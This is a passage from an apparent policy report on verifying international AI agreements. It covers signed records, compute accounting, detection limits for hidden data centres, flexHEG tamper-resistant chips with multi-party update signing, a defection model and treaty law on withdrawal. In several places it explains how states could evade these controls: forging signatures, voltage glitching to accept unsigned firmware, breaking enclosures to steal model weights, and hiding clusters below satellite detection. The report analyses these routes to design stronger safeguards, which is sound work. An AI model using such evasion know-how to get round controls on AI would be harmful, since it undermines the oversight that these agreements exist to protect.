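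A also has to trust whoever holds the signing key. If B controls the provider, B can have a false record signed or leave an action out. Omissions are harder to hide when the action crosses a border. If B's agent orders DNA from a supplier in A, the supplier has its own copy of the order, and A can look for a matching record from B. If the supplier is in B, A has no copy of the order to check against B's records.

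Attestation and signed records both assume that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. AI research is now finding weaknesses in some cryptography. The December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that the companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. It also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. But if a state learned of a serious flaw in a signature scheme before its rivals did, it could forge evidence of compliance. A software update can replace a scheme that runs in software, but a key built into a chip may last as long as the chip. An agreement would be safer if it also used evidence that does not depend on the same signatures, such as re-run samples or reports from inspectors.

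### Accounting for every known chip

All these methods examine machines that B has agreed to show. To support the completeness claim, A has to account for the working time of every chip it knows about and then look for chips it does not know about.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, outsiders verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified time is too short for a violation. The review developed this method mainly for limits on training, where a violation takes an enormous amount of computing.

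Verifying how chips spend their time works less well for inference than for training. Suppose B has 10,000 declared chips and A can verify 99 percent of their time. The other 1 percent equals 100 chips running continuously. If these were H100s working at their theoretical maximum, they would need almost four months to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, but they could answer a forbidden question within seconds. Asad and Grunseid needed four B200 chips to serve their model of 229 billion parameters, so 100 B200s could run 25 copies.

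Restricting the connections between groups of chips, one of the review's most promising ideas for training, would not help prove that a runtime constraint is running. The restriction would prevent the groups from training a large model together but leave enough capacity for ordinary text inference.

For inference, the review suggests keeping a model's weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre, so that nobody could run the model elsewhere without stealing the weights. This could support the completeness claim for a single closely guarded model, but not for an open-weight model or one that B has trained in secret.

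### Searching for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten study how small a hidden facility can be before the search for it fails. Their July 2026 paper defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the computing threshold at which a measure stops working. As the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails before the controls on new chips or monitored facilities do.

A large data centre can be identified from space mainly by its cooling equipment, which has to be big because the centre gives off so much heat. A small data centre is harder to identify because it looks like an ordinary building.

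| Size in H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody has disguised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

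One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records can't easily distinguish small facilities either, because millions of businesses use about as much power as 100 chips. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility company, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

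Sales records can narrow the search for hidden clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of these are traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

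These estimates assume that B does not try to hide anything. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that A cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Employees may also reveal a secret site. According to the MIRI review, whistleblower programmes and interviews will probably be effective for many kinds of claim, though a smaller site employs fewer people who could report it.

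Proposed treaties would require monitoring chip clusters far smaller than those satellites can reliably find. MIRI's draft starts at 16 H100 chips, which is 625 times below that limit. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare start at roughly 100 and 1,000 chips. These treaties could require states to declare such clusters, but the other parties would have little chance of finding an undeclared one.

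A single hidden server could be enough to breach the ban on help with biological weapons, so no known search method can support the completeness claim for that ban. The export condition's limit of about 570 chips is also well below what searches can detect, although the exporting state knows where it first delivered the chips. The residency clause is easier to verify because A doesn't have to search B for secret computers if checks inside A's hospitals stop the records from leaving. The completeness claim then concerns A's own systems, which A can inspect at any time.

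### Estimates of what is ready, and when

The main studies seem to disagree about how soon verification could work. In 2024 the MIRI review concluded that inspections could start immediately but that the vast majority of the mechanisms it considered needed years of research. It estimated that one design for a secure processor attached to existing AI chips could be ready in under two years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford in July 2025, reached a more optimistic conclusion: states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It found the prospects much worse for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. In September 2026 Ansari estimated that attestation was two to three years away and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten.

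Much of the difference comes from how much physical access each study assumes. According to the MIRI review, access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and many agreements should be verifiable even at short notice if governments want them enough. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think a monitored data centre can be controlled with today's technology, because inspectors could watch the chips and, as a last resort, cut the power. They do not examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was doing this properly at home. Ansari instead asks what providers could offer through their services. The quickest option therefore depends on inspectors, and most methods that don't need them are years away.

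Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. This is plausible for a known company in a declared data centre, but the studies give much less reason to expect that it would work for a government that hides a few hundred chips.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about timing. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, and its twelve authors include researchers from China, the United States and the United Kingdom. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They call for testing and for discussions with public authorities and companies. They are also concerned with how to conduct verification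 research that both countries can trust. If one state alone designed the device that certified its own compliance, the other would have little reason to trust the result.

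## Shared rules locked into AI chips

Rival states might trust a device if they jointly designed it, jointly monitored its production and could reprogram it only with each other's approval. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), the tamper-protected processors mentioned earlier, are the most developed proposal of this kind. They are mainly relevant to premise 4, that no party can remove the constraint alone before the others can respond. B's government can replace an agreed filter on an ordinary server whenever it likes, but on a flexHEG chip it would need the other states' signatures or a way to break the chip's tamper protection.

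The design comes from a three-part study that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie), discusses how states could use the chips in an agreement.

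### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. In the version that Petrie and Aarne find most promising, all data and instructions pass through it on their way to the AI chip, so it can check or stop them. Its design would be public, which is realistic for a small, simple processor. Nvidia would be very unlikely to publish the design of its main chip.

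Suppose a developer in country A lets country B's government run a model in B's own data centre, as long as the agreed filter that blocks help with biological weapons always runs with it.

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only approved flexHEG chips can unlock them.
2. B's chips send signed statements of the firmware and filter they have loaded. If these match the agreed versions, the developer's own flexHEG chips release the key.
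3. A researcher in B sends a prompt. The guarantee processor lets an answer out only if the filter has checked it, and nobody in A sees the prompt.
4. If B copies the weights to an ordinary chip, it gets only scrambled data.

Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. B can use the model privately, A can agree never to withdraw that access, and A knows that B can't remove the filter. The filter still makes the same kinds of mistakes as any other classifier. To enforce the residency clause, a chip could work only if a trusted server confirmed that the chip was nearby.

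Encrypting the data takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations for each byte. An H100 chip can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours and perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share it would need is

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 percent.

Encrypting all data exchanged between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

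The enclosure protects both processors from the owner of the machine. A fine conducting mesh in its walls changes its electrical properties if someone drills through it, and other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature. If the agreement only requires the chip to report on its own use, visible damage is enough, because an inspector will find it later. If the chip enforces rules, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the intruder gets in, since an owner who has decided to break the agreement openly won't be deterred by visible damage.

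Petrie and Aarne suggest that the enclosure could wipe the chip's secret keys, discharge capacitors into its circuits or ignite a reactive material on its surface. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip, and every opening for air or coolant is a possible way in.

Public evidence suggests that the best existing enclosures are very hard to break, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break them. They find it hard to estimate the cost per chip. If a specialist needed a week for each chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 200 years of work, and other governments might well notice the effort. But stealing a model's weights may require breaking only one chip, and B could then run the stolen model on ordinary chips without the filter. The enclosure therefore protects a limit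 on total computing better than it protects the filter in the example.

David Dalrymple's original concept was more ambitious. His chips would have enforced the rules perfectly by themselves, so no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. The overview, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't observe malicious intent, many safety properties can't yet be defined precisely, and a new technology won't be flawless. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore expect that inspectors will have to visit the chips occasionally, which requires a register of owners and locations.

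### Signing, expiry and deadlock

Any shared ruleset will need changes, if only to fix bugs. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a few major states or groups of states act as "approvers", and the factory stores each approver's public key in every guarantee processor.

1. Programmers write an update, and each state's experts examine it.
2. Each state that agrees signs the update with its secret key.
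3. Data centres load the update. It can arrive on a portable drive, so the chips don't need an internet connection.
4. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against its stored keys, counting each approver once. It installs the update only if all three have signed.

A state that disliked a new rule could choose not to install it, so every version of the rules expires, for example after three months. A clock in the device tracks the time, and a chip without a valid version locks. In that case, a state could still use the old rules for up to three months after its rivals had adopted the new ones. A shorter period would reduce that delay but make more work for every data centre.

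Expiry can turn an ordinary disagreement into a crisis. Suppose version 7 expires on 31 March. In January, A discovers a way around the biological filter and proposes version 8, which closes it. B refuses to sign because the new filter would block some of its vaccine research. If nothing else happens, every flexHEG chip in all three countries stops working at the end of March, including those in hospitals. As the date approaches, each government can demand concessions in return for its signature.

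Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current version. A and C sign the extension, and the chips run under version 7 until the end of June while talks continue. Hospitals keep their AI services, but the filter keeps its flaw. When every approver has to agree to a new rule, the state most willing to accept the risk decides how strict the rules can be.

Choosing how many signatures an extension needs is also difficult. If one were enough, B could sign version 8 in public and then secretly extend version 7 for chips in a hidden data centre. If two of the three approvers have to sign, any two can pressure the third by refusing together, although they would also lock their own chips unless they had found a way around the rules. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a majority would require both signatures, so either country could still cause a shutdown.

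There are partial remedies. Chips could prove which version they were running, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost. Each approver could keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that refused to sign conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie say this idea needs more research. Or an expired chip could fall back on a permanent "baseline ruleset" that allowed small or previously approved workloads. That would make deadlock much less damaging, but the approvers couldn't force anyone to repair a flaw in the baseline.

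An attacker might also bypass the signature check. On chips without suitable protection, a brief, precisely timed voltage change during start-up can make the processor accept unsigned firmware. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to resist this attack.

### Watching the factory

A state could also tamper with the chips before anyone installed them. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of the main blocs watch the factories in person and by camera. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor at a randomly chosen site. Customers would receive randomly selected finished devices, so a state that had corrupted one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

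Inspectors would also take a small random sample of devices for more thorough tests. They would try to trigger the self-disabling mechanism and compare detailed images of some chips with the public design. The formula for re-running a sample of answers also gives the chance that this sample includes at least one compromised device. If inspectors sample one in every 1,000 devices and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance is about 63 percent. It rises to 95 percent for 3,000 compromised devices and falls below 10 percent for 100. The chance of detection is lower if the tests sometimes miss the fault. Here too, a small breach is likely to go undetected, so a state that needs only one compromised chip to steal a model would run little risk of being caught.

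The blocs would also have to trust the design. They could build it together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to insert. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the total. However, either bloc could then disable the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

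Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. This arrangement wouldn't suit the guarantee processor, because a bloc that made its rival's processors might build in a hidden way to restrict them.

### Chips that lack the mechanism

Even perfect flexHEG chips wouldn't constrain the millions of AI chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all the leading designs. The previous generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturers start.

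The estimate applies to frontier development, which needs huge numbers of the newest chips. Chips too old for that work can still run trained models, so the wait would be longer for rules about inference. Engineers could shorten the wait by adding the mechanism to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the best place for it, because data from other servers already passes through the card and operators can replace it. But a mechanism outside the main chip is easier to disconnect than one inside it.

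Governments would need to count and register the remaining chips. Aarne and Petrie think that governments could find most of them, since a few large companies own the great majority. But it is easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips to specific buildings, although it looked only at large facilities.

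New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company makes all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip printing. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A country with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without the mechanism, but building a useful stock would take time, during which the other states could respond. In that respect the design satisfies premise 4 well.

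Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt the graphics cards in home computers. Criminals could use these cards to run or retrain models, but Aarne and Petrie expect the weights of powerful models to stay inside flexHEG devices, where criminals couldn't get them. That is reasonable for closed models but not for open-weight ones.

### Prototypes and money in 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which almost certainly won't happen. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the mechanisms most needed to verify treaties were still in research and development, and named flexHEG-based verification as one of four priorities for further work.

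An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which can give clues to what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose a project costing $10 million to $100 million to build a working version. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing servers, but would otherwise have to wait for the chipmakers.

Companies are meanwhile developing some of the components for their own customers. The commercial product most similar to the enclosure may be a line of AMD chips described by Sugue (2026) in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*. A layer of sensors covers the back of each chip, and the chip won't start if someone damages or removes the layer. AMD is selling these chips to defence, infrastructure and finance customers who want to keep intruders out, whereas the enclosure in a flexHEG agreement would probably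 have to keep out the chip's owner.

OPAQUE, a security company, has published an open standard that locks a model's weights to approved machines, as controlled deployment would require. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Another company, Lucid Computing, raised $13 million in November to sell hardware-backed evidence of where a model ran, according to *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). Its product gives this evidence to customers and regulators but would not by itself make a chip comply with a treaty.

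Petrie and colleagues expected early demand to come from companies protecting their models and from American export controls. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* similarly argues that with better verification, the United States could export chips widely and still have guarantees about their use. But the export rule Petrie and colleagues had in mind, the AI Diffusion Rule, has since been rescinded. The chip-tracking clause in the defence bill could replace some of that demand, though only for evidence of location.

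### Blocking a breach or reporting it

States could use the same chips for a verification-based agreement, in which the chips report compliance, or a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips block forbidden computations.

| | Verification-based | Ruleset-based |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Has to show that someone opened it | Has to disable the chip first |
| How a state breaks the agreement | It stops complying | It defeats the hardware or makes unrestricted chips |
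| How rivals can respond | They can drop their own limits at once | They remain bound until they can unlock their chips |
| Main danger | A sudden race | One state is free while the others are not |

The main advantage of a ruleset is that it lasts. A leading AI power can abandon a verification-based agreement as soon as it feels strong enough, but it can't rewrite a ruleset alone, so weaker states keep some say over how that power uses AI. The rules would also bind people who don't fear punishment, such as a terrorist group with stolen chips. And if the chips enforced the rules reliably, governments could track them less closely.

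Even so, Aarne and Petrie judge that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. Suppose B's engineers secretly search the firmware for two years and find a flaw that unlocks every flexHEG chip. B unlocks 100,000 of its own chips, and A finds out a month later.

If the agreement relied on verification, A's chips were never locked, so A can abandon its limits that afternoon and B's lead is about a month. If it relied on a ruleset, A's chips still enforce the rules, and lifting them takes an update signed by B. B won't sign, so A has to find a flaw of its own or build new chips while B's lead keeps growing. If A and B are the only approvers, B could also refuse to extend the current version and wait for A's chips to lock.

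Aarne and Petrie worry that a software flaw could let a state disable the rules on all its chips at once, and they find it difficult to rule out such a flaw. The state would then gain a larger lead over the others than if it had to open each chip by hand. The possibility alone might deter states from joining.

A ruleset would do better if B could gain a permanent advantage or cause a catastrophe within a few hours of breaking the agreement. A's freedom to respond would then be of little use, and only blocking the computation would help. Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario particularly plausible in April 2025, but models have become much more capable since then. The ban on help with biological weapons is also closer to this scenario than a limit on training is, because a model can give the forbidden answer in seconds and nobody can take it back.

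A verification-based agreement could also end very badly. Each state would have large data centres that it was keeping off the forbidden work only by choice, and if the agreement collapsed, every state could start that work at once.

States could combine the two approaches by having the chips block a few clearly defined computations and report on everything else. A state could also voluntarily lock its own chips for a fixed period, which the study calls a binding commitment. If a rival cheated, the state would be free of the lock when the period ended, without needing anyone's signature.

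### A model of the temptation to defect

Aarne and Petrie support their judgement with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If one secretly breaks it, a race begins, and the model has three quantities:

- W is the value of winning the race.
- q is the chance that the first state to defect wins.
- p is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.

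Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are each worth 0. The first defector can therefore expect

W × (1 − p) × q.

Defection pays if this is more than 1, which is the same as saying that p is below

1 − 1 / (W × q).

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the first defector has a 75 percent chance of winning. Then W × q is 1.125, and defection is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 11 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit rises to about 33 percent. The table gives the limit for other values.

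| Value of winning | 55% chance of winning | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never pays | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 9% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 39% | 56% | 63% |

The columns show how A's speed of response affects B's incentive to race. If A can respond at once, B's chance of winning stays close to 50 percent. If A remains locked in for a year, B's chance might be 90 percent, and B would be tempted to race even if doing so were fairly dangerous.

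A ruleset also blocks many attempts to cheat, an effect the model doesn't include. If only one attempt in five succeeded, and failures left the odds even, the average chance of winning would be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 percent. That is almost as reassuring as quick detection. However, a state can search for a flaw in private and defect only after finding one, when its chance of winning is 90 percent.

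Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for winning and 10 percent a reasonable minimum for the risk of catastrophe. With those figures, the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. They support the 10 percent figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. They expect the danger to be greater in an uncontrolled race.

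The assumed value of winning, 1.5, is harder to defend because it implies that a government cares mainly about keeping what it has. If the government instead valued resources in proportion to their amount, and expected to hold a third of them under the agreement, winning would be worth 3. The agreement would then fail at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe even if the first defector had only a 55 percent chance of winning. The governments' own beliefs about the risk also matter more than the surveyed researchers' estimates, because a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see little reason to stay in the agreement.

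The model makes losing to a rival as bad as a nuclear war or extinction, which is another strong assumption. If defeat were worth 0.5, the first defector could expect

(1 − p) × (0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = (1 − p) × 1.25,

and defection would pay at any risk below 20 percent, instead of 11. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that real states can cheat a little, that small violations need not end an agreement, and that a state far enough ahead could use its lead to make the race safer. In addition, they assume that the agreement removes the major risks entirely. If some danger remained, keeping the agreement would be worth less than 1.

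The stability condition also doesn't determine what a state should do if it suspects that its rival is about to defect. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and the first defector wins 75 percent of the time. A state that trusts its rival gets 1 by cooperating and 0.9 by defecting, so it cooperates. But if the rival defects, the state gets 0.3 by cooperating and 0.6 by defecting at the same time. On average, cooperating is therefore better only if the state puts the chance of its rival defecting below 25 percent. If quick detection cut the first defector's chance of winning to 55 percent, that threshold would rise to 85 percent.

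## Who controls the rules: consent, sovereignty and withdrawal

The harder a constraint is to remove, the more a government will want to know who can change it. Under a written treaty, a state keeps several ways to narrow its commitment, suspend it or leave. Premise 5, that states will consent to the constraint and keep consenting, depends partly on how many of those options remain once chips or servers apply the rule automatically.

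### The rights a state keeps when it signs

Most of the general law on treaties is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in 1980. The table lists the freedoms that matter most here and what software would need in order to preserve them.

| What a state may want to do | Position under a written treaty | What software would need |
|---|---|---|
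| Enter a reservation, which excludes or changes a clause for that state | Lawful unless the treaty forbids it or it would defeat the treaty's purpose | A different version of the rule for that state |
| Act on its own reading of the text | Usual in practice until the parties or a tribunal settle the question | A way to run two readings at once |
| Refuse an amendment | The old text generally continues to bind it | A rule that no update takes effect without its signature |
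| Suspend the treaty after another party's breach | Lawful if the breach is serious enough | A way to unlock its chips without the other party's signature |
| Withdraw | Lawful on the treaty's own terms, or if all the parties agree | Chips that stop applying the rule when it leaves |

Reservations would complicate the software because they apply between pairs of states. Suppose state B reserves the right to process foreign patients' records at home in an emergency. State A may then do the same with records from B, but not with records from C. The software would have to check both states each time, and ten parties form 45 pairs. A ban on weapons could hardly work with such exceptions. States have accepted a weapons ban without them before, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles.

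A government would probably care more about losing the freedom to act on its own interpretation of the agreement. If A thinks translating a record counts as processing it and B disagrees, B's hospitals can keep translating under a written treaty while A complains. If software enforces the agreement and classifies translation as processing, the hospitals have to stop and B has to complain. Any delay in settling the dispute then benefits the state whose interpretation is in the code.

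### Suspending or leaving while the chips still refuse

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party commits a "material breach" if it repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the other state may then suspend or end it. If there are more parties, the others may do so together, and a single state may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example of this last case, and a treaty limiting dangerous AI would probably qualify too.

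If B secretly unlocks its chips, A has a good legal case for suspending its own limits. But A cannot lift the rules on flexHEG chips without B's signature, so that right is of very little practical use. The parties could let A and C unlock their chips without B once both certify a breach, but two states that wanted to escape the rules could then accuse B falsely. Having a tribunal decide whether a breach occurred would be harder to misuse, but it would be slower and would require evidence that A's intelligence service might not want to share.

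A departing state may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the treaty allows any party to leave after 12 months' notice, and B does so. The Vienna Convention releases B from any further duty to perform the treaty, but B's chips still block whatever the last version of the rules prohibited. When that version expires, the chips stop working altogether unless both A and C sign an extension for a state that is no longer a party. A could therefore punish B for leaving lawfully by not signing.

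The treaty could prevent this with a delayed release. Each of B's chips would hold an update, signed in advance by all the parties, that removes the rules 12 months after B's government submits a formal notice. The other governments would receive the same notice and have a year to respond. This would largely reconcile premise 5 with premise 4, which requires only that the others can respond in time. However, it would also give B's engineers a new way to try to unlock a chip early, by speeding up its clock.

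The release need not cover everything on the chips. For example, a developer in A might have lent B a model on the condition that a filter always ran with it. On the day B left the agreement, its chips could delete that model and then run B's own models freely.

Some states would object to any release, because they often fear withdrawal most. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act anticipates this problem in nuclear trade. A country that receives American nuclear material must normally guarantee that safeguards on it will continue for as long as the country holds it, even if the cooperation agreement ends. Governments have thus accepted controls that outlast an agreement in return for equipment they wanted. But a government can expel the inspectors those safeguards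 rely on, which it could not do with a lock inside a chip.

### Binding oneself and depending on others

In March 1921, Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, but Germany argued that it was entitled to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

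On this view, a state that accepts a runtime constraint is using its sovereignty, not surrendering it. A practical argument for accepting one is that other governments will not give anything in return for a promise they do not believe. For example, a leading AI power that wanted other countries to stop building rival systems might have to show that it could not later turn its own systems against them.

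The *Wimbledon* case also shows how a runtime constraint would take away a government's option to break a treaty and accept the consequences. Germany was able to stop the ship, and the court ordered it to pay damages afterwards. If the canal had opened automatically, Germany would not have had that choice. Governments rarely want to break a treaty, but they value the option because nobody can foresee every emergency in which keeping a promise would be disastrous.

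A state that consents to a constraint also becomes dependent on the people who run the system that enforces it. Those who hold the signing keys can refuse to extend the current rules. Whoever writes an update settles questions that the negotiators left open. A hardware supplier may also know of a weakness that its customers cannot find.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests several precautions against a dishonest supplier. Existing commercial security chips would probably not be good enough, since their makers design them to resist weaker attackers and are under pressure to release new products quickly. An open design would be better, and governments could pay for one. If rival blocs still distrusted each other, they could put one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Independent security researchers could also be given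 randomly chosen devices to attack. These measures would do much less to limit the key holders, because the design itself gives them the power to refuse.

### One request in four countries

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels at which a country may control AI computing. It may host the data centre, be home to the company that provides the cloud service, or be home to the company that sells the chips. One request can involve a different country at each level. For example, a clinic in Kenya might send a question about a patient to a model that a French company runs on American chips in a Finnish data centre.

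| Country | Connection to the request | What its government can do today |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Home of the clinic and the patient | Forbid the clinic to use the service |
| Finland | Territory of the data centre | Inspect the data centre or close it |
| France | Home of the cloud provider | Order the company to refuse certain customers |
| United States | Home of the chip vendor | Restrict new chips, repairs and software updates |

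A licence mechanism in the chips would change the American position most. The United States can now block future deliveries, but the chips already in Finland keep working. If those chips needed a new licence every few months, whoever signed the licences could stop the chips from working. The three levels leave out this power and the power of the model's developer, who could be in a fifth country.

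Kenya has the least influence, although its patient has the most at stake. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A ruleset that the United States and China wrote would therefore not legally bind Kenya, but the clinic would still receive the refusals.

Many countries are in this position. Hawkins and colleagues found AI computing from the major public clouds in only about 30 countries, and outside China most of it depends on American chips. A government with little computing could run an open-weight model at home on a few machines. It would then control the territory and the operator but not the chips.

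It could also ask for a share in the decisions. The members of the African Union, for instance, might hold one signing key together, though they would have to agree on how to use it. *International Security Applications* points out that if two rival blocs each supply overlapping parts of the device, countries outside both can trust it as long as they trust the blocs not to collude. If the United States and China built the device together, other countries could fairly safely assume that the two had not colluded on a secret backdoor. They could not safely assume the same about the rules, because the two would write those together openly and could agree on terms that suited them both.

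### Three disputes over hidden control

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions and American experts who said that techniques for locating chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in off switch would give hackers and hostile states a way in.

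The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed weak Chinese demand for the newer H200 to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Still, the suspicion was understandable, because a location check that American lawmakers regard as a way to verify compliance may look to a Chinese official like part of a mechanism for shutting chips down remotely.

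In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. It is unclear from this account who decided to disconnect him. Later that year, the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with an open-source German product. Keeping the court's data in the Netherlands would not have solved the problem, because American sanctions bind American companies wherever their servers are.

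Suspicion can also last for decades without proof. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the Internet's traffic, relies on curves that everyone agrees to use. For a US standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers that generated the curves but did not explain where it got them. Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the inputs that had produced the seeds.

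The suspicion was reasonable, because many cryptographers believe that the NSA did plant a weakness in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. *International Security Applications* mentions that case when it recommends that rival states justify every design choice to one another. The NSA could have avoided more than two decades of doubt if it had published records of how it generated its seeds. For a shared AI chip, such records would take little effort to produce. They would be less convincing for the enclosure than for the cryptography, since engineers have no mathematical proof that a physical barrier works.

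### Appeals and emergency overrides

A government may agree to a filter in principle and change its mind when the filter blocks its own scientists' work. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked about a million requests a day. If one in a thousand led to an appeal, reviewers would receive 1,000 cases a day. At an hour each, 125 people working eight-hour days could decide them all, which is within the means of an international organisation.

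Deciding who the reviewers should be is harder. If B's officials hear appeals from B, they can approve those from its weapons scientists. If an international panel hears them, foreigners will read B's unpublished vaccine research. B's officials could decide each case and let the panel re-examine a random sample, but a sample would probably miss a single dishonest approval. Treaties also mostly give rights to states, so a researcher might first have to persuade a ministry to take up the case. EU law is a better model here because it already lets people demand human review of some decisions that a computer makes alone.

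Some refusals need to be overridden before an appeal can be heard. Many hospitals have a "break the glass" procedure, which lets a doctor open a restricted record at once and alerts staff to check the reason later. A similar procedure would suit the residency clause well. If one of A's patients collapsed in B, a doctor there could read the record, and A's hospital would learn of it the same day. Overriding the export condition would also do limited damage, since a customer could use only a day or two of extra computing before the exporter responded.

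The ban on help with biological weapons is different because a single answer might do harm. An override could require another state's approval, but in an epidemic it might come too late. Governments would also be most tempted to override the rules in a military crisis, when their rivals would be least willing to believe the explanation.

### Private queries and changes to the rules

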